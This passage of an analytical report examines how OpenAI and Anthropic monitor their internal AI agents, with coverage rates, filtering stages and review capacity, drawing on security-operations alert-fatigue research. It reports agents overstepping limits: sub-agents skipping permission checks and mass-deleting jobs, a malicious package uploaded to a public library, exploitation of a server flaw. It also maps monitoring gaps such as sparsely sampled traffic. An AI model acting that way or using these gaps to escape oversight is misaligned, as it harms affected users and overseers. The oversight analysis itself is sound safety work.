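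One solution is to set the threshold for whole runs. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) studied monitors that predict after every step whether an agent will end up with a wrong answer. They recorded the most suspicious score in each successful run and chose a threshold that only a set share of those scores would exceed. On one question-answering dataset, a threshold applied to each step was meant to flag at most 40% of successful runs but flagged 60%. The threshold for whole runs cut this to 12%, but the share of failing runs it caught also fell, from 84% to 36%. Their full method, which tracks how the scores change over the run, caught 78% of failing runs and flagged 31% of successful ones.

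Those monitors looked for failures, which are common. Monitors that look for rare harm need much lower false positive rates. By Sadhuka and colleagues' formula, a laboratory would need about 30,000 runs known to be harmless to be 95% sure that its false positive rate was below one in 10,000. It would also have to do this again when its agents began to work for longer, because the highest score in a run tends to rise with the number of steps.

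Another solution is to call a person for only some flags. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies for how long to wait before responding to a signal, since acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. When the monitor blocks an action by Anthropic's coding agent, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can look for a safer way. A person gets involved only after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. At a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, about 55% of harmless runs with 200 checked actions would interrupt somebody without this rule. The delay is tolerable because the monitor has already stopped the action. Offline monitoring checks actions after they happen, so an agent could delete three sets of data before a third flag brought in a person.

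### Grouping flags from parallel runs

Parallel runs often share a prompt, a piece of code or a tool, so they can all go wrong together. If an instruction to 300 agents names the wrong folder, all 300 may try to write where they shouldn't, and the monitor raises 300 nearly identical flags within minutes. A monitor that averages 500 false alarms per million runs may therefore raise few for several weeks and then many at once.

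Grouping related flags lets a reviewer handle them as one case. *Hierarchical Incident Clustering for Security Operation Centers* presents a tool that lets security analysts deal with a group of related incidents in one action. At ten minutes per flag, reading 300 flags takes 50 hours, while a reviewer might investigate the group in one hour. Grouping can also reveal a shared cause. If one agent writes to the wrong folder, it looks like an isolated mistake, but if 300 do, the instruction may be at fault. Partly for this reason, Reid and colleagues recommend that laboratories give reviewers tools to search and cluster the records of many agents.

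The right size for a group is not always clear. The seven runs in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents included four of the same evaluation, all attacking the same target. Grouping the runs by incident gives four cases. But the same outside company had built all the evaluations, and each had a configuration error that left internet access open, so treating all seven runs as one case would also be reasonable. A hierarchical tool lets the reviewer see both groupings.

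Grouping also lets a single mistake affect many runs. Suppose all 300 flagged runs are harmful and reviewers wrongly dismiss 10% of harmful cases. If different people review the runs separately, they miss about 30, but somebody almost certainly notices the problem. If one reviewer judges them as a group, there is a 10% chance that the reviewer dismisses all 300. The average number of missed runs is the same, but only grouping creates a substantial chance that nobody notices the problem.

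In March 2023, security products at many organisations began to flag the desktop app of 3CX, a maker of telephone software. According to Fortinet, a security company, many organisations took the flags for false positives and exempted the app. Almost a week later, further activity showed that attackers had compromised it. Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms* criticises 3CX for doing very little about the flags. Identical alarms in many places can result from a fault in the detector or from an attack on something that all those places use.

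Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers sometimes dismissed flagged training environments as false positives, and that flawed ones stayed in training longer as a result. Each environment sets a task that a model may attempt many times, so a decision about the environment applies to every attempt. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

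Opening a few runs from each group helps only when the runs in the group are alike. If three of 300 runs are harmful and a reviewer opens five at random, the chance of seeing a harmful one is about 5%. It is safer to group runs by what the agents did and what resulted than by the flag's wording, and to keep any exception as narrow as possible.

### Ranking and summarising cases

When there are more flagged runs than reviewers can check, the order of review strongly affects how many harmful runs they find. If reviewers have time for only 50 of the 572 flags that remain after the second stage, they would find about six harmful runs by checking in random order and 50 with a perfect ranking.

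A ranking has to account for both how likely a flag is to be real and how much harm the run could do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a model that graded the severity of flagged sessions from 0 to 10. A 0 meant an action that the user could fully reverse in their own workspace, a 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending a person any action that is irreversible, is unfamiliar or affects outside parties.

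Any ranking of flagged cases can place an important one too low for a person to see it. Anthropic's first-stage monitor flagged two incidents in which Claude mass-deleted jobs on the company's computing cluster, but the second stage did not pass either to a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage emphasised the most dangerous kinds of behaviour, and says it would have wanted to see both incidents.

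Reviewers usually start from a summary because a transcript can take hours to read. Anthropic summarises in layers, with a model condensing many flagged transcripts into a short list for researchers. Each layer can drop a detail that later matters, and even an accurate summary can leave out a mistake. For example, the agent that used a single fruit fly to represent a whole group did compare walking speeds with the light on and off, so a summary that mentioned only the comparison would be accurate but would not alert anyone to the mistake.

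A summary can also repeat the agent's own mistaken account. In one of the cybersecurity incidents, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while reasoning repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that its newer offline monitors would have missed this run, because the agent's reasoning led the monitor to treat the harm as not real. When Anthropic showed individual tool results from the run to separate copies of the same model, without the preceding context, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This suggests that a human or AI writing a summary should look at some of the results before reading the agent's explanation.

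*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that reviewers count an explanation as evidence only if it makes a check possible, such as a test or a replay of the agent's actions. By that standard, a summary should cite the exact steps behind each claim so that the reviewer can open them. The reviewer would still need the transcript to find anything the summary left out.

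## What OpenAI and Anthropic send to human reviewers

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described how they monitor their own agents and how many cases their staff read. Both figures work out to roughly 50 cases a week, out of a very large amount of agent activity. But they measure different things, which matters when estimating how much review is possible.

### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for its internal coding agents. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time, and it had access to the whole conversation, including everything the agent saw, its written reasoning and its tool calls. It worked offline, and OpenAI said that higher-severity cases went to human review within 30 minutes.

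Those 30 minutes cover sending a case to a person, who still has to investigate it. At the writing speeds that Long and colleagues cite, a coding agent can produce 61,000 to 85,000 tokens in half an hour, so it may be well past the flagged action when a reviewer opens the case. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, noted that a faster system could eventually check actions before agents carry them out.

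According to the same report, the monitor read tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where an agent consistently works towards a hidden aim of its own. About 1,000 conversations reached moderate severity, and OpenAI passed them to its safety oversight and security incident teams. Many of these came from staff deliberately testing the system. If there were 30 million runs, about one in 30,000 led to a moderate alert.

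Severity is partly a matter of judgement. In one case OpenAI described, an automated process repeatedly asked an agent for the time. After hundreds of requests, the agent began to reply with instructions of its own, including one to delete the folder that holds a user's login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to manipulate the user. The agent may also have been trying to make the requests stop. A reviewer who reads only the dangerous command would probably rate the case as more severe than one who has also read the earlier requests.

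The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and some that they had not. This suggests that the monitor does at least as well as attentive staff. But employees report only what they notice, so the comparison doesn't show how many harmful runs both missed.

OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that the company was working on the rest. Out of 30 million runs, 0.1% would be 30,000, many times the number that led to a moderate alert.

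An outside check in the summer produced a lower estimate. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's system for three weeks. They could read the company's code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. One of their main aims was to estimate how much agent activity OpenAI monitored. A blog report by Bot Mutiny, *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), gives the estimate as roughly 75% to 94% of internal agentic traffic.

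The two figures may both be right. OpenAI's 99.9% was a share of coding traffic, and agentic traffic may be a broader category. A laboratory can cover nearly all of its coding agents and still leave much of its agentic traffic unread if its staff start using agents for other work. The outside estimate also applies to the system as it stood up to 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it.

### What Anthropic's monitors read

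Anthropic described its monitoring in the April 2026 risk update that accompanied the model Claude Mythos Preview, and in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Two offline monitors, separate from the one that blocks commands in Claude Code, read internal traffic. One reads only the agent's output at each step, including its reasoning. The other also reads the input, meaning everything in the agent's context at that step. This usually includes most of the run so far, so the second monitor has much more to read, and Anthropic applies it to a sample.

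ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, sets out the August sampling rates:

| Agent activity | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other steps with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Actions with possible impact, from common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
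| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Input and output | 0.02% |

The monitor that reads both input and output also checks everything the output-only monitor flags.

A 25% sample of actions covers much more than 25% of runs. In a run with ten actions that could have an impact, the monitor has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of reading at least one, and that action's input includes many of the earlier steps. This is why Anthropic could say in April that the monitor covered most prompts from its most common agent software. In August, according to ai.rud.is, the monitor read roughly half of the tokens from such software at some point.

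At a lower sampling rate of 0.2%, the monitor has only about a one in three chance of reading any part of a 200-step run. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, mainly because of cybersecurity incidents. According to ai.rud.is, all of those incidents occurred in traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, quotes the instructions on what the monitors should look for. Monitors should flag severe violations of what the user intended, deception about what the agent has done, sabotage of the task, and anything that weakens the company's security or makes agents harder to observe. They should also look for steps towards eight specific routes to large-scale harm, such as poisoning the training data of future models. thezvi would add a category for anything the monitor cannot explain, because a run that makes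 no sense may be the first sign of a problem nobody has thought to list. That seems right in principle, but such a broad category would produce many more false alarms.

### From flags to 50 transcripts a week

In April the output-only monitor flagged 1.2% of the traffic it read. The other monitor flagged 0.3% in an early version and 1% after Anthropic had it reason in writing before reaching a verdict. The newer version caught more in most of the company's tests, but it sent the next stage more than three times as many flags per unit of traffic.

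The second stage discards 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads both input and output. A model then summarizes the rest, and about 30 summaries a week reach a researcher. The company's AI control researchers study how to keep a model from doing harm even if it tries to. They read roughly 50 transcripts a week across both monitors.

Suppose that Anthropic's monitors flag 100,000 transcripts a week, the second-stage filter discards 95% of them, and people read 1% of the remaining 5,000. The filter then cuts the number of transcripts by a factor of 20, and the summarising and ranking cut it by a further factor of 100. In this example, which transcripts a person reads depends even more on how the model summarises and ranks them than on the filter.

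The filter may have become stricter since April. thezvi calculates from the August report that the second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, and points out that it also filtered out most of the harmful cases in two of the company's tests. If nearly all the 100,000 flags in the example are false alarms, about 540 would remain after the second stage, and people would read roughly one in eleven of those.

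Fifty transcripts a week is a very small sample of the work agents do. If the 30,000 or so agents that Anthropic had running in August worked around the clock, they would work about five million agent-hours a week, and researchers would read one transcript for every 100,000 of those hours.

In April, Anthropic also relied partly on its employees, who usually review Claude's work themselves because they know it tends to write vulnerable code, overstate research results and make simple mistakes. But they may now be reviewing less of it. The August report describes automated reviews of code changes, and thezvi takes it to imply that people no longer do most of the company's internal code reviews. If so, the 50 transcripts make up a growing share of the human checking.

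When a researcher finds something strange, they report it on the company's internal chat, and staff decide how much effort to put into investigating it. After an investigation, they may reverse what the agent did, search for similar actions, or change how they train the model. Anthropic says it is more likely to assign a full team to a major problem, and less likely to investigate a rare failure with no clear path to serious harm. It had not evaluated how well these investigations work.

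### Why the two weekly figures are not comparable

OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts over five months come to about 46 a week. This is close to Anthropic's 50, probably by coincidence.

OpenAI counted every conversation that its monitor graded as moderately severe. If the company ran twice as many agents and they behaved the same way, the count would roughly double. Anthropic counted the transcripts that its researchers read, starting from a list of the most concerning ones. That number doesn't have to change when there are more agents or they behave worse. The April and August reports both put it on the order of 50, although Claude was leading far more of the company's research and development by August. OpenAI's figure therefore comes closer to measuring how much review its agents' behavior required, while Anthropic's comes closer to measuring how much review its researchers did.

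OpenAI's figure also distorts the comparison because it includes many conversations in which staff deliberately provoked the monitor. If half of the 1,000 conversations were tests, real agent activity produced about 23 moderate alerts a week. If four-fifths were tests, it produced about nine. Staff also tend to run tests in batches, so reviewers may have had some very busy weeks and others with almost no alerts.

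OpenAI's figure also includes only conversations that reach a fixed severity level, whereas researchers who read the top 50 transcripts on a list will read some minor ones in a quiet week and may leave out some serious ones in a bad week. The units differ as well, because OpenAI's figure counts conversations, which can each contain several tasks, while Anthropic's counts transcripts, and a single task can produce several of those if the agent delegates work to sub-agents.

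We can't tell from either figure how many cases the reviewers could have handled. If a moderate alert takes 20 minutes to investigate, OpenAI's 46 alerts take about 15 hours a week, less than half of one full-time job. If each takes four hours, they take 184 hours a week, enough work for four to five full-time reviewers. To judge whether the reviewers can keep up, we would need to know how many there are, how long each case takes, how many cases are waiting, and how often the reviewers reach the right verdict.

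Outside reviewers have not settled this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report, so they could test Anthropic's reasoning but could not check the weekly count against the transcripts. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact parts of it, but made no redactions.

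Anthropic has published better evidence about capacity from its review of training environments, the tasks on which its models practise. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one that the automated checks flagged. Anthropic says that faulty environments "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them", and in April it froze changes until it had rebuilt the process. This shows reviewers falling behind, which the weekly counts do not, but judging an environment is a different job from judging an agent's run. An environment can be kept out of training until someone approves it, while an agent that offline monitors have flagged has already acted.

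### Deleted jobs that reviewers did not see

In two incidents in the April update and one in the August report, agents did visible damage by deleting large numbers of computing jobs, but no reviewer received a case.

In the two April incidents, Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently carried out mass deletions, and Anthropic's second stage filtered both out. The lack of intent may help explain why. The April update assesses the risk that a model will act against its principles in ways that lead to serious harm, and it explicitly excludes honest mistakes. A filter that concentrates on the most dangerous behaviour is poorly suited to catching an agent that deletes other people's jobs by accident, even though the people who lost their work would want someone to investigate.

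More reviewers would not have helped, because the cases never entered their queue. Anthropic would have had to change what the second stage looked for, which would have given reviewers more cases to read. Accidents are far more common than sabotage, so a filter that passed on every accident could easily fill a list of 50 with them. A laboratory could send accidents to a separate queue, with reviewers who know the affected systems, and leave the researchers to look for deliberate harm.

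The August case produced no flag. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company neither logged this employee's AI use nor monitored it offline. Old instructions led the main agent to start sub-agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff discovered the agents only because the jobs had disappeared.

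Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. This is plausible, but the company acknowledges that it can't confirm it, because there is no monitoring record from which a reviewer could work out what the agent was trying to do. If the sub-agents had altered data without deleting anything, quite possibly nobody would have noticed.

This incident also shows why a laboratory can't judge its monitoring coverage by counting employees. One unmonitored person started an agent, which started several more, and none of them were monitored. Anthropic has since added controls that block actions in advance, which would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping the permission checks. At the time of the August report, though, its offline monitoring still did not cover everyone who used agents on sensitive clusters.

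### Wider monitoring since August

Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

The company made a larger change to its evaluations. Until the summer, it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has now added a monitor that checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar monitor for its training environments. These alerts add to reviewers' work, but they are less urgent than flags from an offline monitor because the model has already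 stopped.

Wider coverage can increase the number of flagged transcripts without increasing the number that people read. If, for example, the number flagged doubles from 100,000 to 200,000 a week and researchers still read 50, the share they read falls from one in 2,000 to one in 4,000. The laboratory still benefits if the ranking works, because the 50 come from a larger pool and should include worse cases.

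The ranking has to handle cases like those in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). In one group of cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some cases involved websites of US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company found that the practical impact was minimal and considered the behaviour much less severe than the summer's cybersecurity incidents. A system that sends people only the most dangerous-looking runs could easily leave out such cases, although they evidently mattered enough for the company to contact the government.

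OpenAI has changed its system as well. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), also from October, lists four automated layers before the human response. The lowest consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical states instead of its text. Above them are a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an investigative agent, and a further automated investigation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, adds that the company uses sandboxes and safeguards that block actions. An action prevented in this way may never reach a reviewer, so the March figure of about 46 alerts a week may no longer reflect what OpenAI's staff receive.

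With this many layers, a reviewer can start from a finished investigation instead of a raw transcript. This could save hours on a complicated case and might let the same staff close many more cases a week, but they would still have to decide how much of each investigation to check.

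## Alert overload in security operations centres

Laboratories have published little about how their reviewers handle a backlog of flags. Computer security teams have had this problem for more than twenty years, and researchers have counted their alerts, interviewed their staff and tested ways to reduce the workload. A *security operations centre* (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and investigates alerts.

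### How a SOC works

A SOC's detection tools monitor network traffic and individual computers, and raise an alert when activity matches a rule. For example, a rule might flag an outside address that tries to connect to hundreds of machines within seconds. A central system collects the alerts, combines them with logs and background information, and queues the results.

First-line analysts decide which alerts need more work. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes how analysts ask questions such as whether the activity is still going on and which programs were running on the server, then search the logs for answers. Most security operations centres have a playbook that sets out the steps for each kind of alert. The analysts close the harmless alerts and pass the rest to specialists, who reconstruct what happened and help to contain the attack.

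Analysts then tune the rules based on what they have learned. If a rule keeps flagging a harmless backup program, they add an exception. If an attack got through without triggering an alert, they may write a new rule.

The typical SOC has about ten full-time staff, and 79% of SOCs operate around the clock (Crowley, 2025, *SANS SOC Survey 2025*). Ten people who each work 40 hours a week can keep an average of 2.4 on duty around the clock, before subtracting time for holidays and other work. Many organisations therefore pay an outside company to watch at night or to do the first round of triage. Outside analysts often know less than in-house staff about the systems they watch, and some have no authority to shut anything down. One interviewee told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts are afraid not to report an alarm to the customer, so they report a lot of them.

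### What analysts mean by a false positive

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and then interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs, most of them in the UK. They recruited through professional contacts, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of problems analysts have than of how common those problems are. Of the 20 people surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed.

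The 99% in the title is one analyst's remark, not a measurement. The analyst said that 99% of the alarms at their SOC were false positives but that "we still have to look at them". The figures given by survey respondents varied widely. One found a real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

When the researchers asked what counted as a false positive, interviewees separated false alarms, where no security event has taken place, from *benign triggers*. In a benign trigger, the tool correctly detects what its rule describes, but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, one tool correctly reported every computer with a vulnerable version of Java, which many companies knowingly keep. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that the analyst's 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers, although they did not count them.

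A more accurate detector would remove false alarms but not benign triggers, which an analyst has to know the organisation to dismiss. One SOC investigated heavy traffic from a client to another company before discovering that the client had recently bought that company. Another SOC served a retailer that sold drop tables. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes database records, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, and the analysts could not switch the rule off.

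The researchers used the interviews to identify five properties of a usable alarm. It should be reliable, meaning that its rule is specific and does not depend on details that soon change, such as internet addresses. It should explain why it went off. Many commercial tools give only a one-sentence description and do not show their logic. It should also help analysts answer the questions they would ask anyway, include context about the network and the business, and be adaptable to each organisation. The researchers did not test whether alarms with these properties lead to faster or better decisions.

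Analysts also have trouble explaining their own verdicts. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own SOC. The employees judged 83% of the cases correctly but rarely gave a correct justification. The percentage is uncertain because the sample was small and came from one SOC. But if experienced staff often reach the right answer and can't explain why, a colleague who reads only their notes will struggle to check their work.

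### How many alerts analysts receive

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, gives the most detailed count. It covers 115.6 million alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, whose SOC has nine members. The alerts came from one network monitoring tool, so the SOC's total was higher.

The tool raised about 135,000 alerts a day in the first part of the study and 25,000 in the second, from December 2020 to July 2022. By then, the SOC had an automatic system that blocked the addresses behind certain alerts. It dealt with 44.9% of them and left about 13,800 a day. The researchers worked with two of the SOC's analysts to sort the alerts from the second period by cause:

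| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3.9 million | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7.1 million | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3.4 million | 23.7% |

The researchers counted an alert as a benign trigger only when they had clear evidence, so the true share is probably higher. About 2.7 million of these alerts came from outside companies testing the centre's defences by arrangement, and another 2.6 million were about faults in the monitoring tool's own logging. Poor records made the sorting harder. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up as a test without documenting it.

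The 1,114 alerts from successful attacks came from three attacks, and one of these raised 1,101 of them. In that attack, in November 2021, the attacker entered a database through an account with no password, which raised no alert. Two minutes later the hijacked machine began scanning other computers, which raised an alert, but almost three and a half hours passed before an analyst recognised the attack and cut the machine off. The other two attacks raised 12 alerts and one alert. The SOC detected the last of these from its single alert, although the tool raised 24,921 alerts that day.

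This tool raised no relevant alert for four of the 11 successful attacks in the whole study. Some of these attackers had logged in with a stolen account and taken a small amount of data, which looks much like ordinary use. Account owners and other parties or tools revealed these attacks. A SOC can therefore have far too many alerts and still lack some that it needs.

Reports on earlier attacks at the centre suggest that staffing affected how soon the SOC noticed them. The SOC operated around the clock, with fewer people on duty at night. More attacks began outside working hours than during them, but the SOC discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning.

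Time per alert is harder to establish. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in SOCs, reports that there is no standard way to measure it, and that most industry figures record how long an alert stayed open rather than how long anyone worked on it. The model assumes 10 minutes of work for a low-severity alert, 30 for a medium one and 60 for a high one. Even at 10 minutes each, 13,800 alerts a day would take about 2,300 hours of work. The nine members of the supercomputing centre's SOC could have examined only a small fraction of them individually.

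Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace with their alerts, and that in many organisations nearly half go uninvestigated. In the same paper, the security training institute SANS calculates that handling 4,500 alerts a day at 10 minutes per alert would take almost 94 full-time analysts. TandemTrace sponsored the paper, which argues for SOCs that combine people with AI. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) cites a study in which SOCs ignored 62% of alerts. These percentages are hard to compare because some may include alerts that software closed automatically, and they do not measure how many of the uninvestigated alerts were real attacks.

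### Surveys of SOC staff and burnout

In SANS's annual detection survey of December 2025, 73% of the security staff who responded said false positives were a main challenge, up from 64% a year earlier (Lemon, 2025, *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey*). The share who said they met false positives "very frequently", which the survey defined as more than 80%, rose from 13% to 20%. About 300 people responded, judging by the report's breakdown. These are respondents' impressions, and the increase may partly reflect who answered. Rapid7, a security vendor, sponsored the report.

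The newest SOC survey, Crowley's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), drew 444 responses, but only about 150 people completed the technology and metrics section. Almost half of the respondents' organisations are headquartered in the United States. Horizon3.ai sponsored one edition, and SANS (2026) thanks several sponsors on its own page. Crowley does not claim that the respondents are a random sample of SOCs.

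Staff turnover is a lasting concern in these surveys. In 2025, 62% of respondents thought their organisation did too little to keep its best people, and the most common tenure in a SOC job was three to five years. In 2026, 26% of respondents chose meaningful work as the best way to retain staff and 24% chose career progression, ahead of training (16%) and money (14%). Reading thousands of harmless alerts offers little meaningful work or career progression.

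Sundaramurthy and colleagues took an anthropological approach to studying burnout from inside three SOCs at educational institutions. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the resulting model focuses on managerial causes of burnout, such as how SOCs assess their analysts' performance. Alahmadi and colleagues themselves emphasise the tedium of checking false positives, which they say can make analysts insensitive to alarms. The two explanations are compatible, since some SOCs judge analysts by how many cases they close, which puts pressure on them to work quickly through alerts that are mostly harmless.

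Managers often count cases for the whole team too. In the 2026 survey, 70% of respondents said their SOC reported the number of incidents it handled, making this the most common metric for the tenth year running. Crowley objects that this number shows how busy a SOC is but not whether it caught the right threats. A laboratory that judged its reviewers by how many cases they closed would have the same problem, and would also reward them for dismissing flags.

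### The Target breach

In 2013 attackers broke into the network of Target, an American retailer, and installed software to steal customers' card details. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a $1.6 million detection system from the security company FireEye, which Target had installed a few months earlier, detected the software and raised an alarm. They report that Target's SOC in Bangalore noticed the alarm and passed it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action.

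The detection system could also have deleted the malicious file by itself, but Target's security staff had turned this function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is not unusual. Most SOCs have seen so many false positives that they do not trust a tool to act alone, because it might disrupt the business.

*CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI triage, uses the Target breach to illustrate the danger of "drowning in noise". The number of alarms may well have contributed, but it does not fully explain the failure, because the tool worked and the analysts in Bangalore picked the right alarm out of the queue. The failure came at the next step, and Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff may have been sceptical of the system's alarms. Extra first-line analysts would probably not have helped. Target needed somebody in Minneapolis to take the alarm seriously and act on it, or an automatic response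 that staff trusted enough to leave on.

### Tuning rules and grouping alerts

Tuning is the oldest remedy for overload, but its effect is hard to isolate. The SOC improved its rules between the two periods, and the daily average at the supercomputing centre fell by 81%. But a wave of scanning by hijacked devices had inflated the earlier figure, so tuning explains only part of the drop.

New rules can also reduce misses. In one of the four attacks that raised no alert at the centre, an attacker used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency. The SOC then wrote a rule to detect this. When someone with an internal account later began mining cryptocurrency, the new rule raised the only alert that revealed this, out of 24,921 alerts that day.

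Exceptions to rules do harm that builds up slowly. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. One rule raises an alert when somebody deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows, including those of its built-in antivirus program. Upgrades to that program trigger the same alert, so a maintainer excluded changes made by machine accounts. The exclusion was sensible, but the rule includes no date or condition for reviewing it.

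Over the nine years, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, or 5.4 additions for every withdrawal. The researchers estimate that 86.7% of exclusions remain in force three years later. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection for an attack technique. The study did not measure how many attacks the exclusions hide. Adding an exclusion quickly solves an immediate problem, while removing one requires finding out why it is there and whether anything still depends on it. A laboratory could avoid much of this accumulation by giving every exception to its monitor an expiry date and an owner.

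Grouping alerts by context can help analysts see a pattern that no single alert shows. At the supercomputing centre, Yang and colleagues added up how rare each type of alert was on a given machine on a given day. All three attacks from the second period stood out for their unusual combinations of alerts, but three attacks are too few to tell how well this would work as a filter. Roelofs and co-authors (2024) tested a related approach on a larger scale, at a company with more than 50,000 employees. Their model combined weak signals from many alerts and identified all 592 known attacks with two false positives. That count excludes any attack that left no trace in the alerts.

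Grouping can also lose information. When one address scanned many machines, the centre's monitoring tool kept the number of alerts down by merging them into one summary, which left out the list of machines. As a result, the researchers could identify the target in only 52% of alerts from the second period. They recovered many of the other targets from connection logs, but the centre deletes those logs after two years. A laboratory that merges 300 flags into one case should therefore keep links to all 300 runs.

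### AI triage

Automated triage usually filters the queue and then ranks what remains, according to the research survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) report the largest published trial of a working system in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*. The system learns from how analysts handled earlier alerts that were of the same type or involved the same user or machine. It scores each new alert, closes those that analysts would almost certainly dismiss, and ranks the rest.

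Over six months, the system processed about 3.1 million alerts for Sophos, a company that runs a SOC for many clients. It closed 61% of them, with a false negative rate of 1.36%. Two of the three authors work for Sophos, so this is the company's evaluation of its own product.

Closing 61% of the alerts saves less than 61% of the work, because the system closes the easiest ones. If those take 10 minutes each and the others take 30, the saving is about 34%. About 1.2 million alerts also remained, or about 6,600 a day.

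Even with a low false negative rate, the system can miss many alerts because it handles so many. In the data the researchers used to develop it, analysts had investigated 13.5% of alerts. If the same was true of the 3.1 million alerts, and the system closed 1.36% of those that deserved investigation, it wrongly closed about 5,700. Many of these errors probably did little harm, since an investigation included more than five alerts on average and analysts could find the incident through another alert. More seriously, the system treats analysts' past decisions as correct. If they regularly dismiss some kind of attack, it learns to do the same, and its measured error rate does not count these misses.

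Newer systems use language models to investigate alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tests agents that investigate one alert by searching a SOC's records for evidence, then decide whether to pass it to an analyst. The paper points out that a closed alert may receive no further review, so an attack that an agent wrongly dismisses can continue unnoticed. An agent's miss rate means little without the number of alerts it passes to analysts.

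*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compared full human review with partial automation in a simulation with 73 attack cases. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks and had to do 76 reviews a day. In the other version, a language model could isolate a machine or user when it was at least 80% confident of an attack, and could close alerts that it judged harmless. People then had only 6 reviews a day, but the SOC contained just 17 attacks, largely because the model had closed alerts from real ones. When there was a response, it was faster, with a median time of 9 minutes instead of 29. But two of the model's 16 interventions a day hit harmless activity, such as an engineer working on an incident.

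AI triage also needs updating as SOCs' priorities change. *REFINE* (2026) criticises earlier systems for applying fixed criteria, and cites a 2025 finding that analysts use language models mainly to understand alerts rather than to decide on them. Crowley's 2026 survey also suggests caution, or at least disorganisation, since 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. Vendors of AI triage advertise complete investigations and large gains in speed, but these remain sales claims until they are independently tested.

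### How far SOC experience applies to AI laboratories

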